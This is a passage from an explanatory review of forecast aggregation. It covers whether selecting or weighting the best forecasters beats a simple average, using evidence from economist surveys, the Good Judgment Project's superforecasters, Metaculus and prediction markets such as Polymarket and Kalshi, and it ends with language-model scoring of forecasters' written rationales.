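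### Two panels with changing members

Most of the evidence comes from two surveys. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Around the middle of each quarter, economists, most of them from business, forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other indicators for the current quarter and the next four. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, in which economists at financial and other institutions give both single figures and the probabilities of different outcomes (ECB 2019). Both surveys keep the forecasters anonymous, so they have less reason to copy the consensus.

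Participation in these surveys is voluntary, so forecasters join, leave and skip rounds. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, counted 309 forecasters in the US survey between 1968 and 2009. On average, they stayed for about five years, or twenty forecasts. Nash (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd*, looked at twelve of the survey's indicators separately. For each, the typical round had 30 to 36 forecasters, the typical forecaster answered 11 to 18 rounds, and 15 to 23 percent of the panel turned over from one survey to the next.

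Newcomers have no record to rank, and economists who took part in different years faced questions of different difficulty. Scoring is also slow. When an economist answers a sixteenth survey in a row, only about eleven of their year-ahead forecasts have been scored, because the outcomes of the others are still unknown. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, did not test the best-member strategy on the US survey because so many participants come and go.

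### How much averaging gains

The full panel's accuracy is the baseline for judging whether a smaller group does better. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, treated each US survey question as a contest, for 20 indicators and every horizon up to 2020, which gave 15,455 contests.

| Forecast | Average error (percent of the true value) |
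|---|---|
| Winner of each contest, known only afterwards | 15 |
| Median of the panel | 19 |
| Plain average of the panel | 20 |
| One economist chosen at random | 22 |
| ARIMA, a statistical model fitted to the last 12 quarters | 31 |

The plain average beat more than half of the economists in only 67 percent of the contests, and beat all of them in 1.5 percent. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), an earlier study of nearly 10,000 forecasts, reached similar figures. It describes one forecast in which about 85 percent of the economists beat the average. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with unbiased simulated forecasters, the average beat most of them in practically every contest. They concluded that the crowd's reputation owes much to people remembering its successes.

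The percentages in the table slightly understate the crowd's performance because a few contests with very large percentage errors dominate the averages. The average forecast was within 5 percent of the truth in 58 percent of the contests, but in about 3 percent it missed by more than the indicator's entire value, which easily happens when inflation or growth is close to zero. Diebold and colleagues measured squared errors for growth and inflation separately and found a larger benefit from averaging, though the economists' shared errors still limited it.

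No rule for choosing economists could reach the winner's 15 percent, because the winner changes from contest to contest. The best a rule could do is somewhere between 15 and 20 percent, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from skill.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In theory, a weighted average of forecasts should be more accurate than a simple average. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error, given each forecaster's accuracy and the correlations between their errors. In practice, weights estimated from past forecasts often do worse than equal weights, mostly because a short record gives poor estimates.

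The two independent judges from earlier have typical errors of 10 and 12, and their plain average has a mean squared error of 61. The best possible weights, about 59 percent on the better judge, would lower that only to 59. Estimating the weights from five past errors per judge raises the expected squared error to 69, because chance often gives the worse judge more weight. The estimated weights need about 28 past answers per judge to match the plain average. If the two judges were equally good, the estimated weights would always do worse on average, with an expected squared error higher by a fraction 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* past answers, or 17 percent after five.

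When economists' errors are correlated, the ideal weights are far more sensitive to differences in accuracy. Suppose two economists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, as Diebold and colleagues estimated for growth, and the better one has a typical error of 10. If the other's typical error is 11, the ideal weight on the weaker economist is 27 percent. At 12 it is 8 percent, and at 13 it is minus 7 percent. But twenty past forecasts measure a typical error of 12 only to within about 2 in either direction, which is too imprecise to tell whether the weaker economist's forecasts deserve a positive or a negative weight.

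The number of quantities to estimate also grows quickly with the size of the panel. For 35 economists, the full calculation needs 35 accuracies and 595 correlations, a total of 630 numbers. Sixteen quarters of a complete panel would supply only 560 forecasts from which to estimate them.

Su and colleagues tested one method that puts no limits on the weights. It regresses past outcomes on the economists' past forecasts and uses the coefficients as weights, which can be negative or very large. Averaged over forecasts of the current and next quarter, its error was 43 to 72 percent higher than the plain average's, depending on the indicator. But it was the most accurate of the eight methods they tried for next quarter's unemployment.

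Nash calculated the expected loss for pairs of forecasters with only two past errors each. Equal weights had a lower expected loss for most pairs, usually by a small margin. Estimated weights did much better when one forecaster was much more reliable than the other. The case for estimating weights therefore depends on whether some economists really are much better or worse than their colleagues.

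### Are the same economists good or bad every time?

Early tests of whether economists differ in skill covered 24 organisations that had forecast the US economy in every period from 1977 to 1982. The differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

D'Agostino and colleagues designed a test for a panel in which economists miss some quarters. To avoid penalizing anyone for forecasting in hard quarters, they divided each economist's squared error by the panel's average for that quarter, then averaged these ratios over all the quarters the economist forecast. A score of 1 matches the panel average, and a score of 2 means twice the average squared error. To see what scores luck alone would produce, they randomly reassigned each quarter's errors among the economists who forecast that quarter, recalculated every score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

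The table gives their results for forecasts of current-quarter output by economists who made at least ten forecasts. The ranges cover 90 percent of the random deals.

| Position in the ranking | Score | Range from luck | Score without the worst fifth | Range from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.32 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32–0.56 |
| Top 5 percent | 0.50 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59–0.69 |
| Top quarter | 0.66 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81–0.86 |
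| Middle | 0.83 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Bottom quarter | 1.13 | 1.11–1.19 | 1.18 | 1.10–1.17 |
| Worst | 6.74 | 1.96–3.36 | 2.17 | 1.64–2.54 |

Luck could explain the best economist's record, but the worst economist did far worse than chance would allow. D'Agostino and colleagues concluded that a small group forecasts very badly, perhaps because its members do not take the survey seriously, and that the other 80 percent are about equally able.

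That conclusion is a little too strong for their numbers. Even after they removed the worst fifth, the economist at the top-quarter mark did better than the range expected from luck on all four kinds of forecast they studied, though by small margins. They also identified the worst fifth using complete career records, so the test does not show that anyone could have picked out the bad forecasters in time to drop them.

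A single large error can also worsen their score a lot. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, point out that a large error in an easy quarter worsens an economist's score much more than a small error in a hard quarter improves it. Someone who is ordinary for nineteen quarters and then misses by four times the usual amount in the twentieth ends up with a score of 1.75. If many of the worst scores arose this way, discarding the occasional wild answer would make more sense than discarding the person who gave it.

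#### The argument over luck

Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, applied the same test to the European survey from 1999 to 2018. At first it seemed to find good and bad forecasters there too. But year-ahead forecasts overlap from one quarter to the next, so an economist who misjudges one year's inflation can be wrong in several surveys running. Randomly reassigning errors separately for each quarter breaks up these runs, so the test underestimates how much forecasters can differ by luck. Once Meyler allowed for the overlap, neither the best nor the worst forecasters stood out. The panel's average was the most accurate forecast when judged over all variables and horizons.

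Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, made a similar correction to the US data but reached the opposite conclusion, finding convincing evidence that some forecasters are better than others. Their simulations preserved both the runs in each economist's errors and the correlations between economists. According to Rich and Tracy, the differences ran through the whole ranking and were not confined to a few very bad forecasters. Rich and Tracy also rejected the hypothesis that forecasters in the European survey were equally able, using a method that compares each economist's accuracy with the panel's average accuracy in the same quarter.

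The finding that bad forecasters are easier to identify than good ones rests mainly on the US study by D'Agostino and colleagues. It was not replicated in Europe, and later work on the US panel found differences in skill at every level.

Rich and Tracy found that some economists do relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones, and that most of the ranking shifts as conditions change. This is the more troubling result for a select crowd, because just before a crisis, a record from several quiet years would favour the economists who do best in calm periods. Economists who were relatively accurate in calm periods for one variable tended to be so for the others. That suggests ranking economists separately for calm and volatile periods, but few have forecast through enough crises for that.

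### Attempts to find a better subset

In *Combining Expert Forecasts*, Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann (2013) tested trimmed means, weights based on past performance, estimated optimal weights and several ways of moderating those weights on the European survey, using only earlier data to build each forecast. Few methods beat the plain average for growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but they warned against assuming that the gains would last, because they had tried so many methods on the same data.

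Bürgi and Sinclair (2017), in *A Nonparametric Approach to Identifying a Subset of Forecasters That Outperforms the Simple Average*, argued that dropping forecasters usually fails because economists' errors are very similar. A few forecasters will then have a better record than the average purely by chance, and ranking by squared error selects them. The paper's method for the US survey screens out forecasters whose good records look like luck as well as those with poor records. The remaining group beat the simple average in later periods, particularly for bond yields, where Bürgi and Sinclair thought real differences in skill were more likely.

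Nash's study shows most clearly where dropping economists helps. It used 326,238 US forecasts of twelve indicators and updated each economist's record as results came in. One method was Budescu and Chen's contribution-weighted model. Another kept the same positive contributors but weighted them with the Kalman filter, which for one-off estimates like these amounts to weighting each economist by one divided by their mean squared error.

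| Quarters ahead | Indicators (of 12) on which contribution weights beat the plain average | Indicators on which Kalman weights for the same economists beat it | Average error reduction from those Kalman weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1% |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 3% |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 4% |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | 4% |

Dropping forecasters and weighting the rest by contribution usually made forecasts worse at the shortest horizon. For consumer spending one quarter ahead, it raised the error by 16 percent. The method did much better about a year ahead, where Nash found that economists differ more in reliability. That fits the idea that select crowds work better when skill varies widely.

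The last two columns suggest that the selection was sound and the contribution weights were the weak part, as several earlier tests of the method had found. Nash reached the same conclusion. The gains are still small, at most 4 percent of the typical error, and some indicators did not benefit. For housing starts one quarter ahead, the Kalman weights were 5 percent less accurate than the plain average of everyone.

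Nash also ranked the active forecasters by accuracy and added them to the average in that order. With only the ten best included, a plain average beat the Kalman filter. As weaker forecasters were added, the plain average quickly got worse relative to the filter, which could give them less weight. Equal weights are therefore good enough once the weak forecasters are removed. Nash compared the plain average with the filter at each group size, so the results don't show how much more accurate the plain average of the ten best was than that of the full panel.

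### Dropping answers instead of people

The median, the trimmed mean and the winsorised mean need no track record, so they suit a panel where many members have none. The winsorised mean replaces the most extreme answers with the nearest remaining ones. In the film committee's forecasts, the plain average was 208, the trimmed mean 210 and the median 215. Winsorising one answer at each end changes 175 to 190 and 235 to 225, which gives an average of 209.

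These methods reduce the effect of extreme forecasts. Suppose 34 economists forecast inflation of 2.5 percent and the thirty-fifth types 25 by mistake. The plain average rises to 3.1 percent, while the other three stay at 2.5. Su and colleagues credit Jose and Winkler (2008) with showing that trimmed and winsorised means can be more accurate and reliable than the plain average, especially when individual forecasts vary widely.

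On a typical survey question the differences are tiny. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that the median was closer to the truth than the mean in 50.4 percent of their contests. The median had a more reliable advantage over individuals, because it is always at least as accurate as half of them, and it beat every economist in 2.6 percent of contests, against 1.5 percent for the mean. Trimming can also discard a good forecast, since an economist who is far from the others may have made a mistake or may be the only one who saw a recession coming.

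#### Trimming probability forecasts

Extreme answers cause a different problem when economists give probabilities for a range of outcomes. The variance of their averaged distribution equals the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their central forecasts. Suppose three economists expect growth of 1, 2 and 3 percent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their averaged distribution has a standard deviation of almost 1 point, so the panel looks almost twice as uncertain as any of its members.

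Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, proposed removing the distributions with the highest and lowest centres, which makes the combined forecast narrower. In the example, only the middle economist would remain. They recommended removing the distributions in the middle instead when the panel's members are overconfident and agree with each other, because the combined forecast is then too narrow. Using data from the US and European surveys, they found that trimmed pools can beat the ordinary average of probabilities. The method requires past forecasts from the panel, to show whether its combined forecasts are too wide or too narrow, but not a record for each member.

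### Between equal weights and zero

Another response to the puzzle is to estimate weights but pull them towards a safe starting point, which statisticians call shrinkage. Diebold and Shin (2019), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, designed a procedure that sets some weights to zero and pulls the others towards equality. In hindsight, the settings that worked best on the European survey discarded most of the forecasters and averaged the few who remained, which amounts to using a select crowd. Because forecasters would not have had that hindsight, Diebold and Shin built simpler rules that average a small subset chosen on past performance. These rules beat both the plain average and the median, and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out to be best.

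Su and colleagues keep everyone and use two sources of information at once. Their regularised ensemble gives less weight to an economist whose current forecast is far from the panel's average, but also pulls each weight towards a starting value based on the economist's past errors. In its simplest version, it picks weights *w* that sum to one and are not negative, and that minimise

sum of *w*² × (forecast − panel average)² + λ × sum of (*w* − starting weight)²

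The number λ sets how much the track record counts. Suppose three economists forecast inflation of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.3 percent, and λ is 1. If all three have equal records, their weights are 34, 39 and 26 percent, and the combined forecast is 2.4 percent instead of the plain average of 2.5. If the third economist has a much better record, with a starting weight of 60 percent against 20 for each of the others, the final weights are 26, 30 and 44 percent, and the combined forecast rises to 2.6. A good record therefore gives an outlier more weight, but less than it would have if weights depended on records alone.

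Su and colleagues tested an average of six versions of this formula on the US survey's forecasts for the current and next quarters, from 2000 to mid-2025. They reset λ every quarter based on the previous sixteen quarters. The table shows how each method's typical error, averaged over the two horizons, differed from the plain average's. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Nominal GDP growth | Change in unemployment | Consumer price inflation |
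|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (10 percent off each end) | −0.1% | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Winsorised mean (15 percent at each end) | −0.2% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Weights from past accuracy | +0.3% | −4.2% | +3.7% |
| Weights from past accuracy and one shared correlation | +0.5% | +0.4% | +2.2% |
| Plain average of positive contributors | +1.1% | +48.3% | +5.0% |
| Regularised ensemble | −4.1% | −5.7% | −2.5% |

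Dropping everyone with a poor contribution score ranked seventh out of eight methods for all three indicators, ahead only of the regression with unlimited weights. It had more error than the plain average in five of the six combinations of indicator and horizon, and 4 percent less error for next quarter's unemployment.

The 48 percent figure comes entirely from unemployment in the current quarter, where the method's scaled error was 2.62, against 0.81 for the plain average. A few extreme quarters can dominate squared errors, and the test period includes the spring of 2020, when unemployment jumped. The 2.62 is also suspiciously close to the method's 2.61 for the next quarter, so the table may contain an error. Without this result, the method looks only mildly harmful.

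These results conflict with Nash's less than they seem to. Su and colleagues tested only the two shortest horizons, and Nash found that contribution weights did worst at the shortest horizon and gained most about a year ahead. Su and colleagues also suspect that changes in the panel's membership contributed to their results. They ran the same methods on a retail sales contest in which the same fifty teams forecast throughout, and there selecting positive contributors beat the plain average by 2.5 percent.

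The regularised ensemble's lead over the plain average was statistically clear for unemployment and inflation and weaker for growth. For the current quarter, it beat the winsorised mean by the most when track records had the most influence on its weights, and it beat the record-based methods by the most when track records had the least influence. For the next quarter, it did best when the two kinds of information had roughly equal influence.

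## Does it work in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets?

Forecasting tournaments have far more people to choose from than surveys of economists do, and many more questions a year to rank them on. The Good Judgment Project made selection central to its strategy in IARPA's tournament, moving its best forecasters into groups of their own each season.

### How the project picked superforecasters

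*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project selected its top forecasters. Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months and produced between 85 and 147 resolved questions, and the project had 1,000 to 3,000 forecasters at a time. Some took part in prediction polls, working alone or in teams whose members could talk to one another. They stated probabilities, which the organisers combined. Others traded in markets with play money. At the end of a season, the project ranked the people in each condition, using Brier scores for polls and earnings for markets, and invited the top 2 percent to become "superforecasters" in the next season.

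When a forecaster skipped a question, the project gave them the average score of the others in the same condition, which made it harder to climb the ranking by answering only easy questions.

Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that superforecasters, the chosen 2 percent, stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If the ranking had been pure luck, they would have been average in the following season. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) takes two figures from *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's book about the project. The year-to-year correlation in accuracy was 0.65, and about 70 percent of the first year's superforecasters were still superforecasters in the second. By chance, only about 2 percent of them would have returned to the top 2 percent. However,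 the project let people keep the title unless they dropped out or asked to leave, so the 70 percent may partly reflect who chose to stay.

Ordinary forecasters' rankings were less stable. Among people who had not reached the top 2 percent and who stayed in the same system for two seasons, Atanasov and colleagues found that ranks in the two seasons had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can greatly raise or lower a season's score. If scores follow a bell curve and the 0.38 correlation holds for the whole crowd, one season's top 2 percent will average about the 82nd percentile in the next. With a correlation of 0.65, they will average about the 94th. The correlation for the whole crowd is probably above 0.38, because leaving out the best performers lowers it.

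### Training, teams and talent

Besides having better records than other volunteers, superforecasters worked alongside one another, and the project paid for them to attend workshops. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were also more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

The project assigned its volunteers at random, so Chen and colleagues' 2012–13 results show how much training and teamwork can help without selection. Training alone and teamwork alone each cut the remaining error of the plain average by a little over a fifth, and together they cut it by 43 percent. The fair comparison for elite teams is therefore with ordinary teams, because comparing them with people working alone would credit selection with gains that came from teamwork.

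Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Results from the third season, when all the superforecasters worked in elite teams, fit that view. Newcomers who had qualified from solo polls had an average Brier score of about 0.196, and superforecasters in at least their second year scored about 0.025 lower. The returning members may have learned something from a year in the elite teams, but the gap may also exist because the least committed had left.

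### Small elite crowds against large ordinary ones

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to fill a market and team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared these with a market and team polls of the other forecasters, whom they call the sub-elite. The elite market had 122 traders and the sub-elite market had 404. The elite polls had 139 people in ten teams, and the sub-elite polls had 430 people. All four groups forecast the same 136 questions, and the table gives their Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

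| How the forecasts were combined | Large sub-elite crowd | Small elite crowd | Elite's reduction in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |
| Team polls, weighted | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
| Team polls, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 | 27% |

The elite crowds were more accurate in both the markets and the weighted polls, with less than a third as many people. Their advantage averaged 0.045, more than four times its standard error. The polls' advantage over the markets was only 0.015, which could easily be due to chance.

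The market result is the best evidence that teamwork does not explain the elite's success. Traders in the elite market worked independently, and 82 of the 122 had also traded in a market the previous season. The elite market still beat the larger one by 20 percent.

Atanasov and colleagues also split each crowd's Brier score into calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The elite crowds' whole advantage came from discrimination. They were no better calibrated than the others, and the elite market was slightly worse.

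Small groups of superforecasters were almost as accurate as all of them together. Atanasov and colleagues repeatedly drew two of the ten elite teams at random and took the plain average of their 24 to 28 members' forecasts. The pairs scored 0.176 on average, 6 percent worse than all ten teams. Every pair also beat the weighted forecast of the 430 sub-elite team members.

The experiment lacks a whole-crowd average. The sub-elite crowds excluded the people the project had already promoted, so the experiment compared the best forecasters with the rest, not with everyone. A plain average of all 569 poll members would have scored about 0.21 at worst, and might have done much better. The published scores don't show how much of the elite's lead would have remained against that average.

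### Was it selection or effort?

The average superforecaster answered more than 70 percent of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) had already linked individual accuracy to engagement with the task, as well as to intelligence, thinking style and past performance. Of the sub-elite forecasters, 62 percent had joined that season, so most had no record in the project rather than a poor one, and the elite had at least a season more practice than these newcomers.

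Selection and effort are hard to separate because a good record partly reflects effort. To measure the effect of elite status itself, the project would have had to leave a random half of its top performers in the ordinary groups, but it invited all of them to join the elite groups. A manager who simply stops counting the weaker members of an existing panel gets the benefit of selection, but not whatever superforecasters gained from working with one another or from the workshops.

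Atanasov and colleagues say that the 2 percent cut-off suited this tournament but is not a general rule. They expect that promoting the top 5 percent would have done little harm, but they could not test this. The superforecasters worked together, so nobody can know how the people just below the cut-off would have performed in their place.

### Weighting forecasters instead of dropping them

The weighted polls in the table show how far a project can get without dropping anyone. The method has four steps:

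1. Keep only the most recent forecasts on each question.
2. Give more weight to people with good past accuracy, people who update often and spend more time on the site, and people who scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.
3. Take the weighted average.
4. Push the result away from 50 percent, because averaging makes a crowd too cautious.

The project set the strength of each step using only data from earlier seasons. In ordinary teams, the first step kept only the newest 20 percent of forecasts. Past accuracy mattered most in the second step, where the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The last step turned a forecast of 70 percent into 78 percent. The method is a softer form of a select crowd, since everyone remains eligible but a few people largely determine the answer.

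For the sub-elite teams, the four steps lowered the Brier score from 0.228 to 0.203, closing 40 percent of the gap to the plain average of the elite teams. Weighting may have helped less than it could have because newcomers had no past seasons to judge them by. For the elite teams, the same method lowered the score by only 0.010, because there were fewer weak forecasts left to remove.

The first step also provides some evidence about effort. The best setting for the elite teams kept the newest 73 percent of forecasts, which suggests that superforecasters' older forecasts were still worth using. Removing out-of-date forecasts still left the ordinary teams well behind, so those forecasts were only part of their problem.

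### Open platforms

Most forecasting sites let anyone answer. Metaculus, one of the largest, publishes a community forecast for each question, a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. A Metaculus employee recalculated this forecast leaving out one user at a time to see whether each had improved it, much as Budescu and Chen did with their contribution scores.

More than 90 percent of users' individual contributions changed the community's Brier score by no more than 2 percent. The average forecast improved the score slightly, but the average user made it slightly worse. These averages differ because a small number of prolific users make a large share of the forecasts, and most of those users improved the score. Among people who had forecast at least 100 questions, the average contribution improved it.

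Individual accuracy was only a rough guide to who improved the crowd's forecast, as it was among the economists Budescu and Chen studied. Users whose average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than always saying 50 percent, were about as likely to improve the crowd's forecast as to harm it.

These results suggest dropping occasional users, but they do not show that doing so would work. The largest effects, good and bad, came from people with few forecasts, where luck has the most influence. The analysis also measured each user's contribution on all the questions at once, leaving no later questions to test a selection on. And since the community forecast is a median, it already prevents most of the damage that one wild answer could do.

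Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports a study of about one million questions on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. Events to which these open crowds gave a probability of *p* percent happened about *p* percent of the time. The crowds were well calibrated without any selection, but selection could still help. The superforecasters' advantage lay in discrimination, and a crowd can be perfectly calibrated while discriminating poorly.

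### Markets already weight their traders

In a prediction market, a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so its price can serve as a probability. As a simple approximation, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by the money behind them. If two traders who believe 40 and 50 percent each stake $100, and a third who believes 80 percent stakes $800, the price is 73 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is about 57 percent. The market gives good judges more weight without anyone having to rank them, because traders who keep winning have more to stake, while those who keep losing run out of money or leave.

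Researchers tested in several 2026 studies whether a small minority of traders actually sets the prices. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram summarises his work with three co-authors on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. About 3 percent of accounts made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The majority of accounts produced most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate.

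To separate skill from luck, the researchers compared each trader's results with those of random trades. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44 percent of the traders they classed as skilled were still skilled in a later period. Raw profit was a much worse guide to skill. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12 percent of the top earners counted as skilled, and about 60 percent of the lucky winners later lost money. Some of the skilled accounts may have relied on inside information instead of forecasting. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) notes that the same researchers flagged 1,950 accounts that might have traded on non-public information, and an insider's success on one question doesn't predict success on the next.

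Other researchers doubt that profits show skill. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied $67 billion of Polymarket trading and found that 1 percent of the profitable users took 76.5 percent of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted prices and waited for others to accept them, so part of their income may be payment for that service. The traders' results persisted modestly from month to month, but Akey and colleagues warn that this may be an effect of which traders remained in the sample.

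Large stakes don't prove knowledge either. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of Polymarket wallets account for 79.2 percent of the money traded, but cautions that these traders were not necessarily better informed.

#### The 2024 election

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses trade-level data from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, for the month before the 2024 presidential election. The traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Kalshi's price favoured Donald Trump, who won.

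Crane and Strumpf contrast this with PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract. Such a limit moves a market closer to weighting all traders equally. In 2016, PredictIt's registered Democrats put 36 percent of their shares on Trump and its registered Republicans put 58 percent, so trading followed party loyalty more closely. In the 2024 national race, PredictIt had a Brier score of 0.219. The four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based forecasting models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

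These scores all depend on one election, and any forecaster who had leaned further towards Trump would have scored better. The state races add little independent evidence, since the same polling errors affected many of them. Kalshi also scored worse than a poll-based model in 24 House races, at 0.241 to 0.192. Those contracts opened only six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total, which may have been too little to interest the traders who correct prices.

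#### Can anyone beat the price by following the best traders?

If a few accounts know more than the rest, an observer might do better by watching only them. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, tested a version of this idea on Polymarket questions with several deadlines, such as whether the US would strike Iran by the end of February, March or December. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on the dates. But once Fan and colleagues took current prices into account, no group's trades helped predict whether an event would happen within days, because prices already reflected whatever the best accounts knew about timing.

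It was also less than their profits suggest. One day before the first news report, prices gave the actual outcome a better than 50 percent chance in only 56 percent of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. They did so for all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions.

### Would a market improve without its losers?

A poor judge only adds error to an average, unless their mistakes offset other people's, but a poor trader also brings money that better-informed traders can win. That money gives informed traders a reason to do research and trade. Gomez-Cram writes that the majority's losses fund the informed minority. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found something similar in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, where ordinary traders bet too often that events would happen. Their losses covered what market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, lost to better-informed traders.

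Brown and Yang (2018), in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, used a natural experiment to study market size. The Queen's Club tennis championships, held in London every June, overlap with football's World Cup or European Championship in even-numbered years. They compared over 13 million prices from the Betfair betting exchange, covering 271 matches between 2008 and 2013. In football years, trades were about 18 percent less frequent before matches and 15 percent less frequent during them, while the typical bet stayed the same size. The gap between price and result was about 13 percent larger before matches and 16 percent larger during them.

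This evidence is weaker than a sample of 13 million prices would normally provide, because the prices come from only three tournaments of each kind. The measure of error also depends on how close the matches were. Even a price that equals the true probability has an average error of 0.48 when the favourite has a 60 percent chance of winning, and only 0.18 when the chance is 90 percent. Brown and Yang found that the players' average ranking was similar in both sets of years, but the matches could still have differed in how one-sided they were. Smaller crowds did better on another of their tests, which checked whether favourites won as often as the prices implied.

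Brown and Yang could not see who had stopped betting. The missing bettors might have held useful information, or they might have been casual bettors whose losses made research worthwhile for others. The bettors football drew away were not chosen for their poor judgment, so the experiment is better evidence about shrinking a market than about discarding its worst judges.

Mistaken trades also distort prices more in thin markets, and the error lasts until a better-informed trader bets against it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets that had fewer traders.

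The Good Judgment Project's elite market beat a market of 404 traders, even though it had only 122 traders and no weak ones to profit from. Its traders competed with play money for places on a leaderboard, so they did not need other people's losses to pay for their research. It also used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and raises the price as people buy. With the project's settings, buying 100 shares of a contract priced at $50 moved the price to $59.87.

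The project had tested this design a season earlier by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people to two kinds of market. Over 147 questions, the Brier score was 0.245 in the market where traders could deal only with one another and 0.211 in the one with the automated market maker. The difference was largest on questions that attracted few traders. An organiser who wants a small market of proven forecasters therefore has to supply the trading partners a larger crowd would provide.

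## Can poor judges be spotted without a track record?

The rankings described so far all depend on scored answers, which newcomers lack and which can take months to collect. The Good Judgment Project needed a whole season to find its first superforecasters. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of skill that appear before any question resolves, such as what forecasters write, how closely they agree with one another and whether their probabilities are consistent with each other. These signs are all meant to predict skill, which *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines as consistently strong performance relative to other forecasters over many questions.

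### Scoring the reasons people give

The project encouraged its forecasters to explain their probabilities in writing. Before language models, software could do little with these rationales except count different kinds of words. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) went beyond word counts, using a program that detects whether a forecaster compares an event with similar past cases.

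Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked for 60 patterns of reasoning at once. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, reads the question, the forecast and the rationale. It gives each pattern 0 if it is absent, 1 if the evidence is mixed and 2 if it is clearly present.
2. A regression on forecasts with known outcomes estimates how strongly each pattern goes with accuracy, and drops the patterns that add little.
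3. The weighted sum of the patterns is the rationale's score.

The person being scored needs no track record, but the second step requires other people's track records. A rationale gains points if it matches the person's forecast, as when someone calls an event very unlikely and gives it a 5 percent chance. It loses points if it treats the outcome as certain, relies on instinct or oversimplifies.

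Scoring 55,463 rationales from the tournament, half of them no longer than 35 words, cost about $400. To adjust for question difficulty, the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it. The rationale score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of people who had written at least ten rationales in a season, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for older text-analysis methods. Single forecasts are harder to predict because luck affects them more. For example, an event correctly given a 10 percent chance still happens one time in ten, which makes the forecast look bad.

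The scores were much better for identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The table shows how much accuracy rose from the first to the last group within each third.

| | Lowest third of scores | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (Brier points) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecasters' season averages (standardized) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

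Forecasts in the lowest of the nine groups were 0.13 worse than the crowd's median, and those in the third group were only 0.04 worse. Above the third group, individual forecasts with better rationales were little more accurate.

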